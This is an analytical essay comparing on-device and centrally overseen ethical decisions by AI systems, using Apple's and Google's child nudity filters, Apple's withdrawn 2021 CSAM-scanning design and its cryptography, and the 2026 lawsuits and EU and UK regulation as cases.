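# Should AI Make Ethical Decisions on the Device or Under Central Oversight?

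## What it means to run an ethical decision on a device

On-device artificial intelligence, or edge AI, runs a trained model on the phone, car or robot that gathers the data, instead of sending the data to a company's servers. Phones already recognise speech and faces this way. Devices now also make some moral judgements, such as whether to show a child a picture, how a car should divide risk between its passenger and a cyclist, or whether a robot should carry out an order. Keeping these judgements on the device protects the privacy of the people whose data is used, but it can also mean that nobody else finds out when the device gets one wrong.

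### One picture, three ways

When a twelve-year-old receives a photograph on an iPhone, a feature called Communication Safety can decide whether to blur it. The feature checks for nudity and, in recent versions, for gore and violence.

According to Apple's support page, in the current feature a model on the phone examines the picture, the phone blurs it and shows a warning, and Apple receives neither the picture nor any sign that the model found something. According to an earlier description from Apple, the parent isn't notified either. If the family has set a passcode, a child under 13 needs it to open the picture, so a parent may well find out, but only because the child asks for it. Any record of what happened stays on the phone.

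Now suppose a server made the same judgement. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, describe this older, centralised arrangement, in which the device sends the data it has collected to remote servers for analysis. The child's device would have to send every photograph it receives, including the hundreds of harmless ones. The operator could easily store each picture with the verdict, the time and the version of the model, but it could also store nothing. A complete record would contain children's private pictures, which a thief or a curious employee might get access to.

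The work can be split between the phone and a server in many ways, which leave quite different records. The phone could judge alone and send only its verdict to the server. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) describes a traffic system in Hangzhou, China, that does roughly this. Computers near the junctions analyse the camera footage and pass on anonymised metadata. The operator of a picture filter built this way would know how often phones blur pictures, but not whether they were right to. Alternatively, a small model on the phone could settle the easy pictures and pass the doubtful ones to a larger model on a server, which would then hold a record of hard cases only. *SoK* (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024), a survey of edge AI, discusses this kind of hybrid. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* (2021) describes another split, in which the phone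 does the matching and Apple can read the results only above a threshold.

The iPhone feature does involve some central review. On iOS 27 and later, a child whose phone detects nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call can report the sender. The picture then goes to Apple, which reviews it and may forward the report to the police. These reports include only pictures that the phone flagged and that a child minded enough to report. They leave out any nude picture the phone missed, and probably any beach photo it blurred by mistake, so nobody could work out an error rate from them.

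### Definitions

Researchers use the word *edge* loosely. *Roadmap for Edge AI* (Ding, Peltonen and colleagues, 2021), written after a seminar of specialists, reports that the field had no common definition of where the edge is or who provides it. Some authors count a small data centre inside a factory as part of the edge. For ethical questions, a narrower sense that excludes such data centres is more useful, because a factory data centre still has an administrator who can inspect it. An *on-device decision* is therefore a judgement that the phone, car or robot computes itself, without a remote server.

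An *ethical decision* is a system's choice to permit, refuse, warn, report or act where someone's interests or a moral rule are at stake. The system doesn't need to understand morality. A model used to blur sensitive pictures, for example, has no concept of modesty or harm. Typically it outputs a score, and the phone blurs the picture if the score passes a cut-off. Its choice is still an ethical decision because people chose the cut-off and decided what counts as sensitive, and a wrong answer harms a child. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (Loke, 2019) reviews connected devices about as broadly, covering cars in moral dilemmas, biased algorithms and automation that takes choices away from its users.

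A *fleet* is all the devices in use that run the same system, possibly in different versions. *Central oversight* is the ability of a maker, operator or regulator to see, compare and correct decisions across many devices. In an *audit*, someone other than the system checks whether its decisions followed the stated rules. A maker can monitor its fleet without checking decisions against any stated rules, and a journalist can audit one phone without knowing anything about the others.

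### Four questions

It is tempting to treat "on the device" and "under central oversight" as the two ends of one line. That is too simple, because the judgement, the rule behind it, the record of it and the power to correct it can each sit somewhere different. Four questions keep them apart, and they apply to phones, cars and robots alike:

- Where does the judgement happen?
- Who sets the rule?
- Who holds the record?
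- Who can correct a mistake?

In the iPhone example, the judgement happens on the phone. Apple sets most of the rule, since it supplies the model and decides what counts as sensitive, while the parent decides whether the feature is on. Nobody outside the phone holds a record. A parent can override a single blur, but mistakes in the model are hard to correct because only Apple can change it, through a software update for everybody, and Apple doesn't hear about the mistakes that children and parents see.

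Google offers a similar filter in its Messages app for Android. Parents control it for supervised children, unsupervised teenagers can turn it off themselves, and it is off for adults unless they turn it on. Google acknowledges that the filter sometimes flags innocent images and sometimes misses nude ones. It also promises that neither the images nor the results reach its servers, so it can't learn from ordinary use how often either error happens.

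### The case for the device, and the case against

Privacy is the argument people usually give first, and it is a very good one for the child's picture, because a server can't leak a photograph it never received. But Ding and colleagues warned in 2021 that edge computing does not guarantee privacy, and *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) argues that where a computation happens doesn't settle which uses of the information are justified. The next arguments are speed and independence from the network. In *Generative AI at the Edge* (2025), Reddi points out that local processing eliminates the round trip to a distant data centre and lets devices keep working when the connection drops. A half-second delay is acceptable for the child's picture but not for a car about to brake.

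The last argument is about power. Wingarz and colleagues worry that AI tends towards monopoly because it needs so much data and money, and that safeguards controlled by a few large gatekeepers might turn into censorship. I expect this argument to work better for models that users choose and run themselves than for ones that come with the phone.

If one company writes the model and installs it on every phone, moving the computation to the device means the company no longer receives the pictures, but it still sets the rule.

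The most basic objection to making ethical decisions on the device is that devices differ. Sen and Dasgupta list policy inconsistency and harder patching among the consequences of mixed hardware and software. The iPhone feature shows how inconsistency can arise unintentionally. Detecting gore requires iOS 27, so the same violent picture can be blurred on one child's phone and fully visible on her brother's older one. Even identical software may produce different results on different hardware.

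Slow updates make the differences last. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Edge Intelligence*, note that cloud models are managed centrally, while models spread over many devices are complicated to maintain. *Position Paper* (2026), on edge systems that adapt after release, adds that monitoring and updating a model can take more energy and time than running it.

Running the model on a device also exposes it to tampering, because whoever holds the device has a copy of the model and can study it or try to alter it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025 and found 27 defence papers on protecting the vendor's intellectual property, mostly against theft of the model. Only three defence papers dealt with integrity, which means preventing anyone from altering the model or its answers. The review also found just two papers on integrity attacks, so we can infer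 little from this imbalance about how common such attacks are.

The remaining objection is that on-device decisions leave no common record. Sen and Dasgupta's table of edge AI's features lists "reduced central logging" under privacy. That seems fair, because the lack of a central log protects the child, but an investigator would ask for that log.

These problems were already known in 2021, when Ding and colleagues listed mixed devices, unclear liability and poor connections. The surveys of 2024 to 2026 mostly add detail. Such surveys show that engineers recognise the problems, but they don't measure how often the problems cause a device to make a bad ethical decision.

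### What an auditor needs

*AuditMAI* (2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to get accurate and relevant evidence to answer concrete questions about an AI system. For example, an auditor might ask whether a fleet of phones blurs what the rule requires.

The auditor first needs to know which versions of the model and the rule were in force. Design documents and training data are a poor substitute for the model itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that the same data or architecture can produce models that behave quite differently, so an informative audit almost always requires the ability to query the trained model.

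She also needs the input, or a stand-in for it, together with the output. The same paper discusses a New York City law on automated hiring tools that requires auditors to use historical data, which shows what the system did to actual people. The law allows constructed test data, which shows what the system would do in cases the auditor thought of, only where there is too little historical data.

Finally, the sample has to represent the fleet. The fleet's error rate is the average of each version's error rate, weighted by the share of pictures that version judges. In a hypothetical fleet where the current version judges 70% of pictures and misses 5% of the nude ones, while an older version judges 30% and misses 15%, the fleet misses 8%, assuming both versions receive the same mix of pictures. An auditor who tests one new phone will report 5%. To estimate the fleet's rate, she needs each version's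 share and test pictures that resemble what children receive.

Running the judgement on the phone removes the real inputs, the outputs and the sample by default, and makes the version harder to establish.

| What the auditor needs | Judgement on a server | Judgement on the phone, by default |
|---|---|---|
| Version of model and rule | The operator can log it with each decision | Open to inspection on a phone in hand, uncertain for the rest of the fleet |
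| Input | The operator can store it | Stays on the phone; the auditor must make test pictures |
| Output | The operator can store it | Appears on one screen |
| Representative sample | The auditor can draw one from the log | None; the auditor has the phones she can get hold of |

The auditor does gain a working copy of the model from the device, but how much that is worth depends on what she wants to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits while varying how much of the model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries she could make, and how much computing power she had. In one task, run across 1,650 small classifiers, she had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, and queries and computing power mattered more than seeing the internals. In another, she had to catch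 a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and seeing the internals was decisive.

Someone who buys a phone to test it can run as many pictures through it as she likes, and the maker has less opportunity to swap the answers than it would on its own server. This is encouraging for tests of, for example, whether the filter treats light and dark skin alike. But the classifiers in the fairness task worked on synthetic data with five input features, which is very different from photographs. Laboratory testing also can't show a parent what the phone did with a particular picture in the past.

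For an investigator to review its decisions, the phone would have to keep a log, and it can. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) describes a question-answering system that ran without a network on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, and recorded the evidence it retrieved, its answers and its checks on them. An investigator can use such records to reconstruct why the system answered or declined, and the EU's AI Act requires this kind of evidence from some systems. The trial used one device and 100 queries per condition, so it shows little more than that local logging is feasible.

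Even if the log is kept on the phone, someone must decide who may read it. Sen and Dasgupta place audit logging in the cloud layer of the architecture they propose, which would restore central oversight but give up some of the privacy that was a reason to use the device. Where bandwidth is short, they suggest logging only when an event occurs, but a phone that logs only its detections has no record of the pictures it missed. The software version is easier to recover, through attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of the software a machine is running. The sample is the hardest to get, because it would take reports from phones picked at random, including phones that blurred nothing, and families would have to agree to send them.

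## Apple's 2021 plan to match abuse images on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before uploading them to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo library. Client-side scanning means checking content on the user's own device, either against a list or with a classifier. The iPhone's nudity filter does this too, but it keeps its results on the phone. The 2021 plan would have sent encrypted results to Apple, and Apple would have reported some users to a child-safety organisation. Apple never released the system, but it published the design in enough detail for outsiders to work out what each party would have known.

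### From photo to report

The phone would first compute a fingerprint of each photo with an algorithm called NeuralHash. *Apple’s CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021) explains that NeuralHash finds a picture's key features and turns them into a string of bits. A cropped, resized or black-and-white copy of a photo should keep the same NeuralHash, whereas an ordinary file hash changes completely if one pixel changes.

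Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) stressed that NeuralHash is not a classifier. It can tell whether a picture is a copy of one on a list, but not whether a new picture shows abuse. People at a child-safety organisation therefore make the moral judgement much earlier, when they decide that an image belongs on the list. In the United States that organisation is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Apple is not allowed to hold the images, so it would have received only their fingerprints.

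The list of fingerprints had to be on every phone, but Apple didn't want users to read it, because they could then check which of their pictures the system would catch. Apple would therefore blind each fingerprint by scrambling it with a secret number before storing it in a table. Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) explains that a photo's fingerprint points the phone to two places in this table. Both hold a value whether or not the photo is on the list, and real entries look just like random filler.

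Next comes private set intersection, a method by which two parties find the items that their lists share without showing each other the rest. In Apple's version only Apple gets the answer. Let H(x) be the point on an elliptic curve that corresponds to fingerprint x, let g be a fixed public point, and let α be Apple's secret number. The table holds αH(x) for each listed x, and Apple also publishes αg. For a photo with fingerprint y, the phone takes a value P from the table, picks two random numbers β and γ, and computes:

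Q = βH(y) + γg

S = βP + γ(αg)

The phone makes an encryption key from S, locks some data with it, and sends Apple the locked data together with Q. Apple multiplies Q by α. If the photo is on the list and P is its entry, then P = αH(y), so αQ = S and Apple can make the same key. Otherwise S looks random to Apple and the data stays locked. The phone does this for both table values. It can't tell whether either one matches the photo, because that would require solving a problem cryptographers consider infeasible.

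Apple called the locked package a safety voucher. It contains the photo's fingerprint and a low-resolution copy, under two layers of encryption. A match opens only the outer layer. The inner layer has one key for the whole account, and each voucher holds one piece of that key.

Threshold secret sharing is the technique for splitting that key into shares. If two shares should be enough to recover the key, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share can be another point on the line. Two points determine the line, and therefore the key, but with only one point the key could still be any height. A higher threshold requires a curve that takes more points to determine. In Apple's example, a secret is split into a thousand shares with a threshold of ten, and someone with nine shares knows nothing about it.

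Apple could still have counted the outer layers it opened. To hide the true number of matches, phones would sometimes send synthetic vouchers, which open like matches but contain junk instead of a piece of the key. Decentralized Thoughts gives the example of an account with 95 apparent matches, of which 25 are real and 70 synthetic. With a threshold of 30, Apple can't open the inner layer of any of them or learn that only 25 are real.

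Once the number of matches passed the threshold, Apple's servers would open the matching vouchers and check the low-resolution copies against the list again, using a second fingerprinting method. Apple's reviewers would then look at the copies. If they saw abuse, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police. A user who thought this was a mistake could appeal.

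| Stage | What the phone can tell | What Apple can learn | What the user can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The photo's fingerprint | Nothing | Nothing, without taking the software apart |
| Blinded table | Its size | The listed fingerprints, but not the images | A checksum of the table |
| Vouchers, below the threshold | Which vouchers are synthetic, but not which photos match | The combined number of real and synthetic matches | Nothing |
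| Vouchers, above the threshold | Nothing more | The number of real matches and a small copy of each | Nothing |
| Human review | Nothing more | Whether the copies show abuse | That Apple has disabled the account |

Apple would thus hold a record of every check but could read only a small part of it. In *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, an assessment that Apple published, Pinkas (2021) compared this with scanning on a server, where the operator has to see every photo unencrypted. He judged the balance between privacy and usefulness "excellent". One drawback is that Apple couldn't have learned from its records how many listed images the system missed, because a voucher for a missed image stays locked, like one for an unlisted photo.

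### Why the threshold was 30

Pinkas also confirmed that the cryptography has a negligible chance of reporting a match between two different fingerprints. But two different pictures can have the same fingerprint. Eric Rescorla of Mozilla pointed out on his blog, Educated Guesswork, that the system would treat such a collision like a true match, whether it happened by chance or through an attack. The rate of false alarms therefore depends on how often NeuralHash gives different pictures the same fingerprint.

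Apple ran 100 million innocent photos against NCMEC's list and got three false matches. A separate test on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults produced none. To be cautious, Apple assumed a false-match rate of one in a million, about 33 times the rate in the first test.

If each innocent photo has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the chance that an account with 10,000 such photos has no false matches is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. About 1% of such accounts would therefore have at least one. If a single match were enough to trigger a review, 100 million accounts of this size would produce about a million false alarms.

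If the errors are independent, requiring a threshold number of matches greatly reduces the chance of wrongly flagging the account. The expected number of false matches in the account is 0.01, so the chance of at least k of them is roughly 0.01^k / k!. That is about 1 in 20,000 for two matches and about 4 × 10⁻⁹³ for 30.

Apple wanted the risk of wrongly flagging any given account to be below one in a trillion. For an account with 10,000 photos, a threshold of five matches would meet that target. Apple said it chose 30 by assuming that every library was larger than the largest one it stored. With 5 million photos, the expected number of false matches is five, and the chance of 30 or more is about 3 in 100 trillion.

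These figures assume that false matches are independent of each other. There is reason to doubt this, because NeuralHash is designed to give near-identical pictures the same fingerprint. A parent who holds down the shutter may take 30 almost identical photos of a child on a swing. If one of them falsely matches a listed image, probably all of them do, and each supplies its own piece of the key. The chance that this burst alone crosses the threshold is then about one in a million.

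False matches could also cluster in certain people's libraries. Open Privacy, a privacy research group, objected that Apple had not said what the test photos showed, and that NeuralHash may not treat all kinds of images alike. Someone who mostly takes the kind of picture that often produces false matches would face a much higher risk than average.

The calculation doesn't apply to a deliberate attack. An attacker could alter 30 harmless pictures until their fingerprints match those of listed images, then send them to a victim who saves them to iCloud. The blinded table doesn't reveal the listed fingerprints, but anyone who has a listed image and a copy of NeuralHash can compute the image's fingerprint.

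The second fingerprint check was Apple's defence against this. Educated Guesswork noted that it had to be secret as well as independent, or an attacker could build pictures that fooled both checks. It would run on servers, so Apple could keep it secret and replace it if it leaked. Human reviewers would follow, so a false report to the police seems unlikely even if the threshold failed. The more likely harm is that a stranger at Apple would look at an innocent person's private photos.

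### What outsiders could check

Nobody can tell from a blinded fingerprint which picture it matches. A government might therefore press a child-safety organisation to add, for example, a protest poster. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reports that, after the first wave of criticism, Apple made the threshold of 30 public and promised to use only images that organisations in more than one country had supplied.

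Under the final rule, Apple would include a fingerprint only if at least two child-safety organisations in separate jurisdictions had submitted it independently. The poster's fingerprint would therefore have to be on both lists. Even then, the reviewers would see a poster rather than an abuse image, so someone would have to coerce them too. Apple said it would refuse any such demand.

Apple offered several ways to check that it kept to the rule. It would build the table into the operating system, which is the same for every user, so that it couldn't give a dissident a special list. It would also publish a root hash, a short checksum of the whole table, which users could compare with the one in their phone's settings. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that the child-safety organisations and an independent auditor could verify the contents, according to MacRumors' *Craig Federighi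 Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features* (2021). The auditor would visit Apple, and Apple would prove that the table contained only the overlap between the organisations' lists. The images and raw fingerprints could stay with the organisations.

These safeguards would let users confirm that their phones had the same table as everyone else's, and let an auditor catch Apple adding an entry of its own. The auditor's check matters because, as the blog Decentralized Thoughts explains, a dishonest operator could otherwise hide extra entries in the table's unused space. The blog suggests proving that this space is empty with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it.

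Neither Apple nor any outsider could verify that the entries stood for abuse images, so everyone would depend on two organisations not making the same mistake or yielding to the same pressure. Security researchers could check Apple's claims about its software, but only if they could take apart a closed operating system. They could not see the second fingerprint or the reviewers' work from a phone, because both were on Apple's side.

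An auditor also couldn't test the matching system by feeding it pictures, as she can with the nudity filter. The system would give her only an encrypted voucher, and possessing the pictures she would need is a crime in many countries.

### The dispute over scanning that reports to a centre

In October 2021, fourteen cryptographers and security researchers argued against client-side scanning in general in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They accepted that Apple had used "some of the top talent" but argued that it had still not found a secure design. The most detailed reply came from two technical directors in British intelligence, one at the National Cyber Security Centre and one at its parent agency, GCHQ. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, which they said was not government policy, Levy and Robinson (2022) found no reason why client-side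 scanning couldn't be safe in many situations.

Abelson and colleagues call scanning on the phone bulk interception run on many small machines. They say that encrypting a message protects little if software has already searched it for the authorities, so the law should treat such scanning like wiretapping. Levy and Robinson concede that moving a scan from the server to the device fundamentally changes its security and privacy properties, but they think good designs can deal with those changes. One of their examples is a language model on a child's phone that recognises grooming, warns the child and encourages her to report the conversation. This is a good design, but it doesn't resolve the objection to Apple's plan, because the child chooses whether anyone else sees the messages. Under Apple's plan, the phone would have sent evidence about its owner without telling him what it had found.

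Abelson and colleagues argue that only policy decisions would limit scanning to abuse images. They expect courts to be asked to block revenge porn next, and then pirated films. Levy and Robinson think this problem is fairly simple to fix. Child-protection organisations would maintain one consistent list, with cryptographic assurances that the public can check, and auditors would examine its contents in private. Levy and Robinson add that the legal and policy side will be harder but solvable.

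Their fix would work against secret additions to the list, but not against a parliament that openly orders Apple to search for something else, since the auditor would then confirm that the list follows the new rule. Abelson and colleagues have the better argument on this point, at least in countries where a company can't refuse such an order.

The reply is stronger on false matches. Levy and Robinson agree that it is relatively easy to make harmless images that set off the detector, but they ask what an attacker would gain, given that a match must pass several independent checks before it reaches the police. Their argument fits Apple's design, which had a threshold, a second fingerprint and reviewers, but it leaves out the loss of privacy during the review.

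Evasion may be the worst problem for Apple's plan in particular. Abelson and colleagues say that knowledgeable offenders can defeat either kind of detector. Levy and Robinson reply that this depends on the crime. A child being groomed won't install a modified app to disable her own protection, but offenders who share images with each other probably will. Apple's plan was aimed at people who store collections of abuse images, and they could avoid detection even more easily by turning off iCloud Photos.

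Abelson and colleagues also warn that phones have many security holes, so criminals, hostile states or a jealous partner might take over the scanner. Levy and Robinson answer only that engineers would have to build it properly, like the rest of the service. Apple's cryptography is a better answer to part of this worry, because it hides the match results from the phone itself. Someone who breaks into the phone therefore can't find out which photos match, but could still plant pictures.

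Finally, the two papers disagree about how much scanning helps. Levy and Robinson report that Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC in 2021 and passed 20,038 of them to local police. That year the police arrested or interviewed over 6,500 people for offences related to child abuse, and over 8,700 children were made safer. But Levy and Robinson say they can't link individual reports to convictions. The figures also cover all kinds of reporting, mostly by services that scan on their own servers, so they don't show what scanning on phones would add.

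### The withdrawal

Apple paused the plan in September 2021, a month after announcing it. In December 2022, Apple told Wired magazine that it had abandoned the plan but gave no reason, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*.

Apple's reasons for dropping the plan became public because of a campaign. On 30 August 2023 Sarah Gardner, head of a child-safety group called the Heat Initiative, emailed Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. She asked Apple to detect, report and remove abuse images in iCloud, as it had once planned, and to give users a way to report them. She thought the 2021 plan had shown that privacy and child safety could coexist, and that it would have removed millions of images and videos. She also argued that detection protects the privacy of the people in the pictures, who never agreed to anyone keeping them.

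Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied the next day (Apple, 2023). He wrote that Apple had consulted widely and concluded that it couldn't carry out the plan without endangering its users' security and privacy. He argued that scanning everyone's iCloud data would give thieves new ways in. Scanning for one kind of content would also invite demands to scan for others, such as political activity, and Apple might have to offer other governments any tool it built for one. He added that scanning on other platforms had implicated innocent parents over pictures of their babies.

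The first point applies more to scanning on a server than to the 2021 design, which did not give the scanner access to the photos. Apple had answered the second two years earlier with the two-jurisdiction rule and a promise to refuse. Neuenschwander now asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool, which is close to what Abelson and colleagues had written. He didn't address Gardner's argument about the privacy of victims, which is the hardest for Apple to answer because the victims suffer the consequences of its decision and have no say in it.

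Around the time it withdrew the plan, Apple also made end-to-end encryption available for iCloud data. For users who turn it on, neither the phone nor Apple now checks the photo library for known abuse images.

### Lawsuits and the European rules in late 2026

Two victims, under the names Amy and Jessica, sued Apple in 2024. They said pictures of their abuse still circulated on iCloud and that Apple had chosen not to use the tools that would find the pictures. According to The Straits Times' *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud*, they sued on behalf of 2,680 people and estimated damages at up to $32.8 billion.

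Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case in July 2026 and barred the plaintiffs from refiling it. She relied on Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post or store. She reasoned that a tool that detects abuse images has to review users' content, so choosing whether to use one is a publisher's decision, which the law protects. No federal law requires Apple to search for these images, and she wrote that lawmakers could fix the problem but her court couldn't.

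The plaintiffs said they were considering an appeal. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (2026) predicts that the case will go next to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and describes the outcome there as unpredictable. *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (Maruf and Duffy, 2026) mentions two other cases from the same year in which plaintiffs got around Section 230 by challenging the design of Meta's and YouTube's products.

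West Virginia's attorney general brought a similar suit in February 2026. A federal court sent it back to state court in July (Dickerson, 2026, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*), and it was still open in the middle of that month. So far, Apple remains free under American law to choose whether to scan.

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law, which opponents call Chat Control, that would require scanning, including client-side scanning of encrypted messages. The European Parliament rejected client-side scanning, and the member states did too after years of negotiation (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The member states' negotiating position of November 2025 no longer contains an explicit duty to scan all private messages. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) say that it still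 pressures companies to scan "voluntarily".

The EU's temporary rules allowing voluntary scanning expired on 3 April 2026, and in July the EU restored them until April 2028. The new version does not cover content that a service has encrypted end to end or is going to encrypt. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* explains that leaving out content that is going to be encrypted rules out client-side scanning, which the old rules did not expressly exclude. Companies can still search unencrypted messages on their own servers.

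The permanent law was unfinished at the start of December 2026. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), so their dispute was about unencrypted content. At least nine member states wanted to let companies look for known and new abuse images and for grooming. Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require a judge's approval.

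The campaigner Patrick Breyer reported in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (2026) that a meeting on 29 September had ended without a deal. The next was due on 8 December. If it also ends without a deal, the temporary rules continue to apply until April 2028.

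## Blocking nude images on children's phones: a judgement that reports to no one

Apple kept the nudity filter it added to iPhones in 2021 but dropped its plan for a system that would have reported matches with known images to the company. The filter uses a classifier, a model trained on many examples, to score each picture by what it seems to show. Because it doesn't rely on a list of known images, it can recognise a photo that a child has just taken. Britain now wants to make such filters compulsory and much stricter.

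### What the child, the parent and the company find out

Communication Safety checks the pictures a child sends and receives. According to Apple, the warning over a blurred picture lets the child message a trusted adult, leave the conversation, block the sender or read advice. A child who still wants to see the picture has to confirm it. Since iOS 18, children under 13 also need a parent's passcode, and iOS 27 gives the parent a slider to uncover part of the picture before deciding. A ten-year-old about to send a nude photo is prompted to let a parent look at it first, but can apparently send it anyway, since Apple mentions the passcode only for viewing.

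Apple's first design would have alerted parents when a child under 13 opened a blurred picture, according to iDrop News' *Apple Unveils New Child Safety Features in iOS 27*. Apple removed the alert before release because of concerns about how abusive parents might react. Parents can now get a less specific alert, which Apple (2026) described in June, when someone enters their Screen Time passcode on the child's device. This should expose a child who has learned the code, but the same code protects other settings, so the alert may have nothing to do with a picture.

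Google's equivalent runs on SafetyCore, an Android system service that classifies a picture only when an app, such as Google Messages, requests it. According to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*, if a parent manages a child's account through the Family Link app, the phone blurs a picture classified as nude. Trying to open it brings up a "speed bump", a screen where the child can read about the risks, block the number or carry on. A child who carries on must confirm once more by choosing "Yes, view". Google describes no parental code at this point and no alert to the parent, but the child gets a notification if the parent switches the filter on or off.

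Neither company routinely receives the results, so only the family using a phone could count its mistakes, and they see only the false alarms and misses that happen in front of them.

### One photograph, several phones

The table shows what happens when the same nude photograph arrives on different phones, assuming that everyone has kept the default settings unless stated.

| Who receives it, and where | What happens |
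|---|---|
| Child of 10, Apple Messages on iOS 18 or later, with a Screen Time passcode | Blur and warning; the picture opens only with the passcode |
| Child of 10, Apple Messages on iOS 17, filter on | Blur and warning; the child can open the picture |
| Child of 15, Apple Messages on current software | Blur and warning; the child can open the picture |
| Supervised child of 10, Google Messages | Blur and warning; the child can open the picture |
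| Child of 15, Google Messages, no parental supervision | The same, unless the child has turned the filter off |
| Adult, Google Messages | Nothing, unless the adult has turned the filter on |
| Child of any age, an app that never calls a classifier | Nothing |

Coverage on iPhones has grown with each version. The filter has worked in Messages since iOS 15.2 and in other supported apps since iOS 17. It now covers AirDrop, FaceTime and shared albums, and it checks photos that a child chooses to send in some third-party apps. The newer check for gore works on FaceTime video messages but not on live calls.

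Other companies can also build the classifier into their own apps. Apple provides a framework that detects whether a picture may contain nudity, and the developer decides how the app responds. Two apps on one phone could therefore treat the child differently even when the model gives both the same result. On Android, pictures that arrive outside Google Messages are checked only if the receiving app uses SafetyCore.

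### What Britain wants

On 18 December 2025 the British government published a strategy on violence against women and girls. In the accompanying announcement, *Protecting young people online at the heart of new VAWG strategy*, ministers pledged to make it impossible for children to take, share or view a nude image on their phones. The strategy itself was weaker. Figueiredo (2025) reported in *UK strategy avoids urging tech firms to add device-level nudity-blocking tools* that the government spoke only of "working constructively with companies" towards this goal. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, was already asking for compulsory measures.

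Apple introduced age checks for British users in spring 2026, with iOS 26.4, before any law required it to. It now turns Communication Safety on automatically for children, teenagers and any adult who hasn't confirmed their age. Ofcom, the communications regulator, praised the decision. The Online Safety Act doesn't require such checks for iOS or the App Store, according to Engadget's *Apple introduces age verification for iCloud accounts in the UK*. But the notice on the phone began "UK law requires you to confirm you are an adult", as quoted in Greenberg's *Apple Introduces Device-level Age Checks to UK iPhones and iPads*.

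On 8 June 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave Apple and Google three months to do more to block nude images on children's devices. The Home Office's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* threatened legislation with fines, and possibly criminal liability for executives as a last resort. It criticised Apple's nudity detection for not covering the camera, search or other companies' messaging apps, which meant children could still take and share nude pictures. The demand applied to both new phones and tablets and those already in use. According to Westminster Brief's *Digital Safety*, a minister told the Commons that the protections should cover the camera, messaging apps, search and file sharing.

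The deadline passed in September, when Andy Burnham was prime minister. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, the culture secretary told Parliament on 8 September that both companies had offered significant changes and that there had been progress on blocking nude pictures instead of blurring them. She said this still fell short and promised a law "as soon as we can". She also said the government would require the apps children use to stop them from seeing or sharing nudity.

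Nandy credited Apple with already "preventing a child from receiving or sharing nude imagery" on iMessage and FaceTime. But according to Apple's own instructions, a 15-year-old can still open the picture after the warnings. The planned law would turn the warning into an actual block.

The next day the culture department's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) set out three principles for the law. The phone must block nude images across all its features, including the camera and third-party apps. The filter must be on by default. Only adults who pass a robust age check should be able to take, view or send such images.

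Figueiredo's *UK law for device-level child protections now in the works* (2026) reported that officials had been told to start drafting, but Nandy gave no timetable. She said the government would reconsider the law if the companies built the protections first. On 10 November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026) still treated the September announcement as the current state of the plan. Ofcom announced new measures against abuse material on 16 November, but those apply to online services and not to the phone itself.

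### The arguments over the law

Child-protection groups mostly support the plan. The Internet Watch Foundation's *On-device nudity detection has 'powerful role to play'* (2026) predicts an "instant and positive impact", because a phone that blocks the picture prevents new abuse material from being created. This seems right for many cases of grooming and blackmail. If a man persuades a girl to photograph herself and her phone blocks the picture, he has no image to threaten her with unless he persuades her to use another device. The NSPCC, a children's charity, wants the law quickly, and the National Crime Agency also supports controls on the device.

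How much abuse the law could prevent depends on where the images come from, because a filter on children's phones would do little about pictures that adults take. Nandy told Parliament that 91% of abuse images were "self-generated by children". Her department was more careful the next day, saying that 91% of the abuse reports recorded in 2024 contained self-generated content. In November, LBC's *Block child sex abuse images on all devices sold in Britain* cited another IWF finding, that 73% of the material analysed in 2025 was not self-generated and probably came from adults' devices. The 91% and 73% figures count different things in different years, so they may both be correct.

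Campaigners drew that conclusion themselves. In November, the former safeguarding minister Jess Phillips and the Conservative peer Lord Nash backed a white paper calling for software to block child abuse images on every device sold in Britain, including adults' devices. *Großbritannien plant verpflichtende Bildkontrolle auf Handys*, on the German site iphone-ticker.de, pointed out that the proposals do not specify how accurate the detection must be or what happens when it is wrong.

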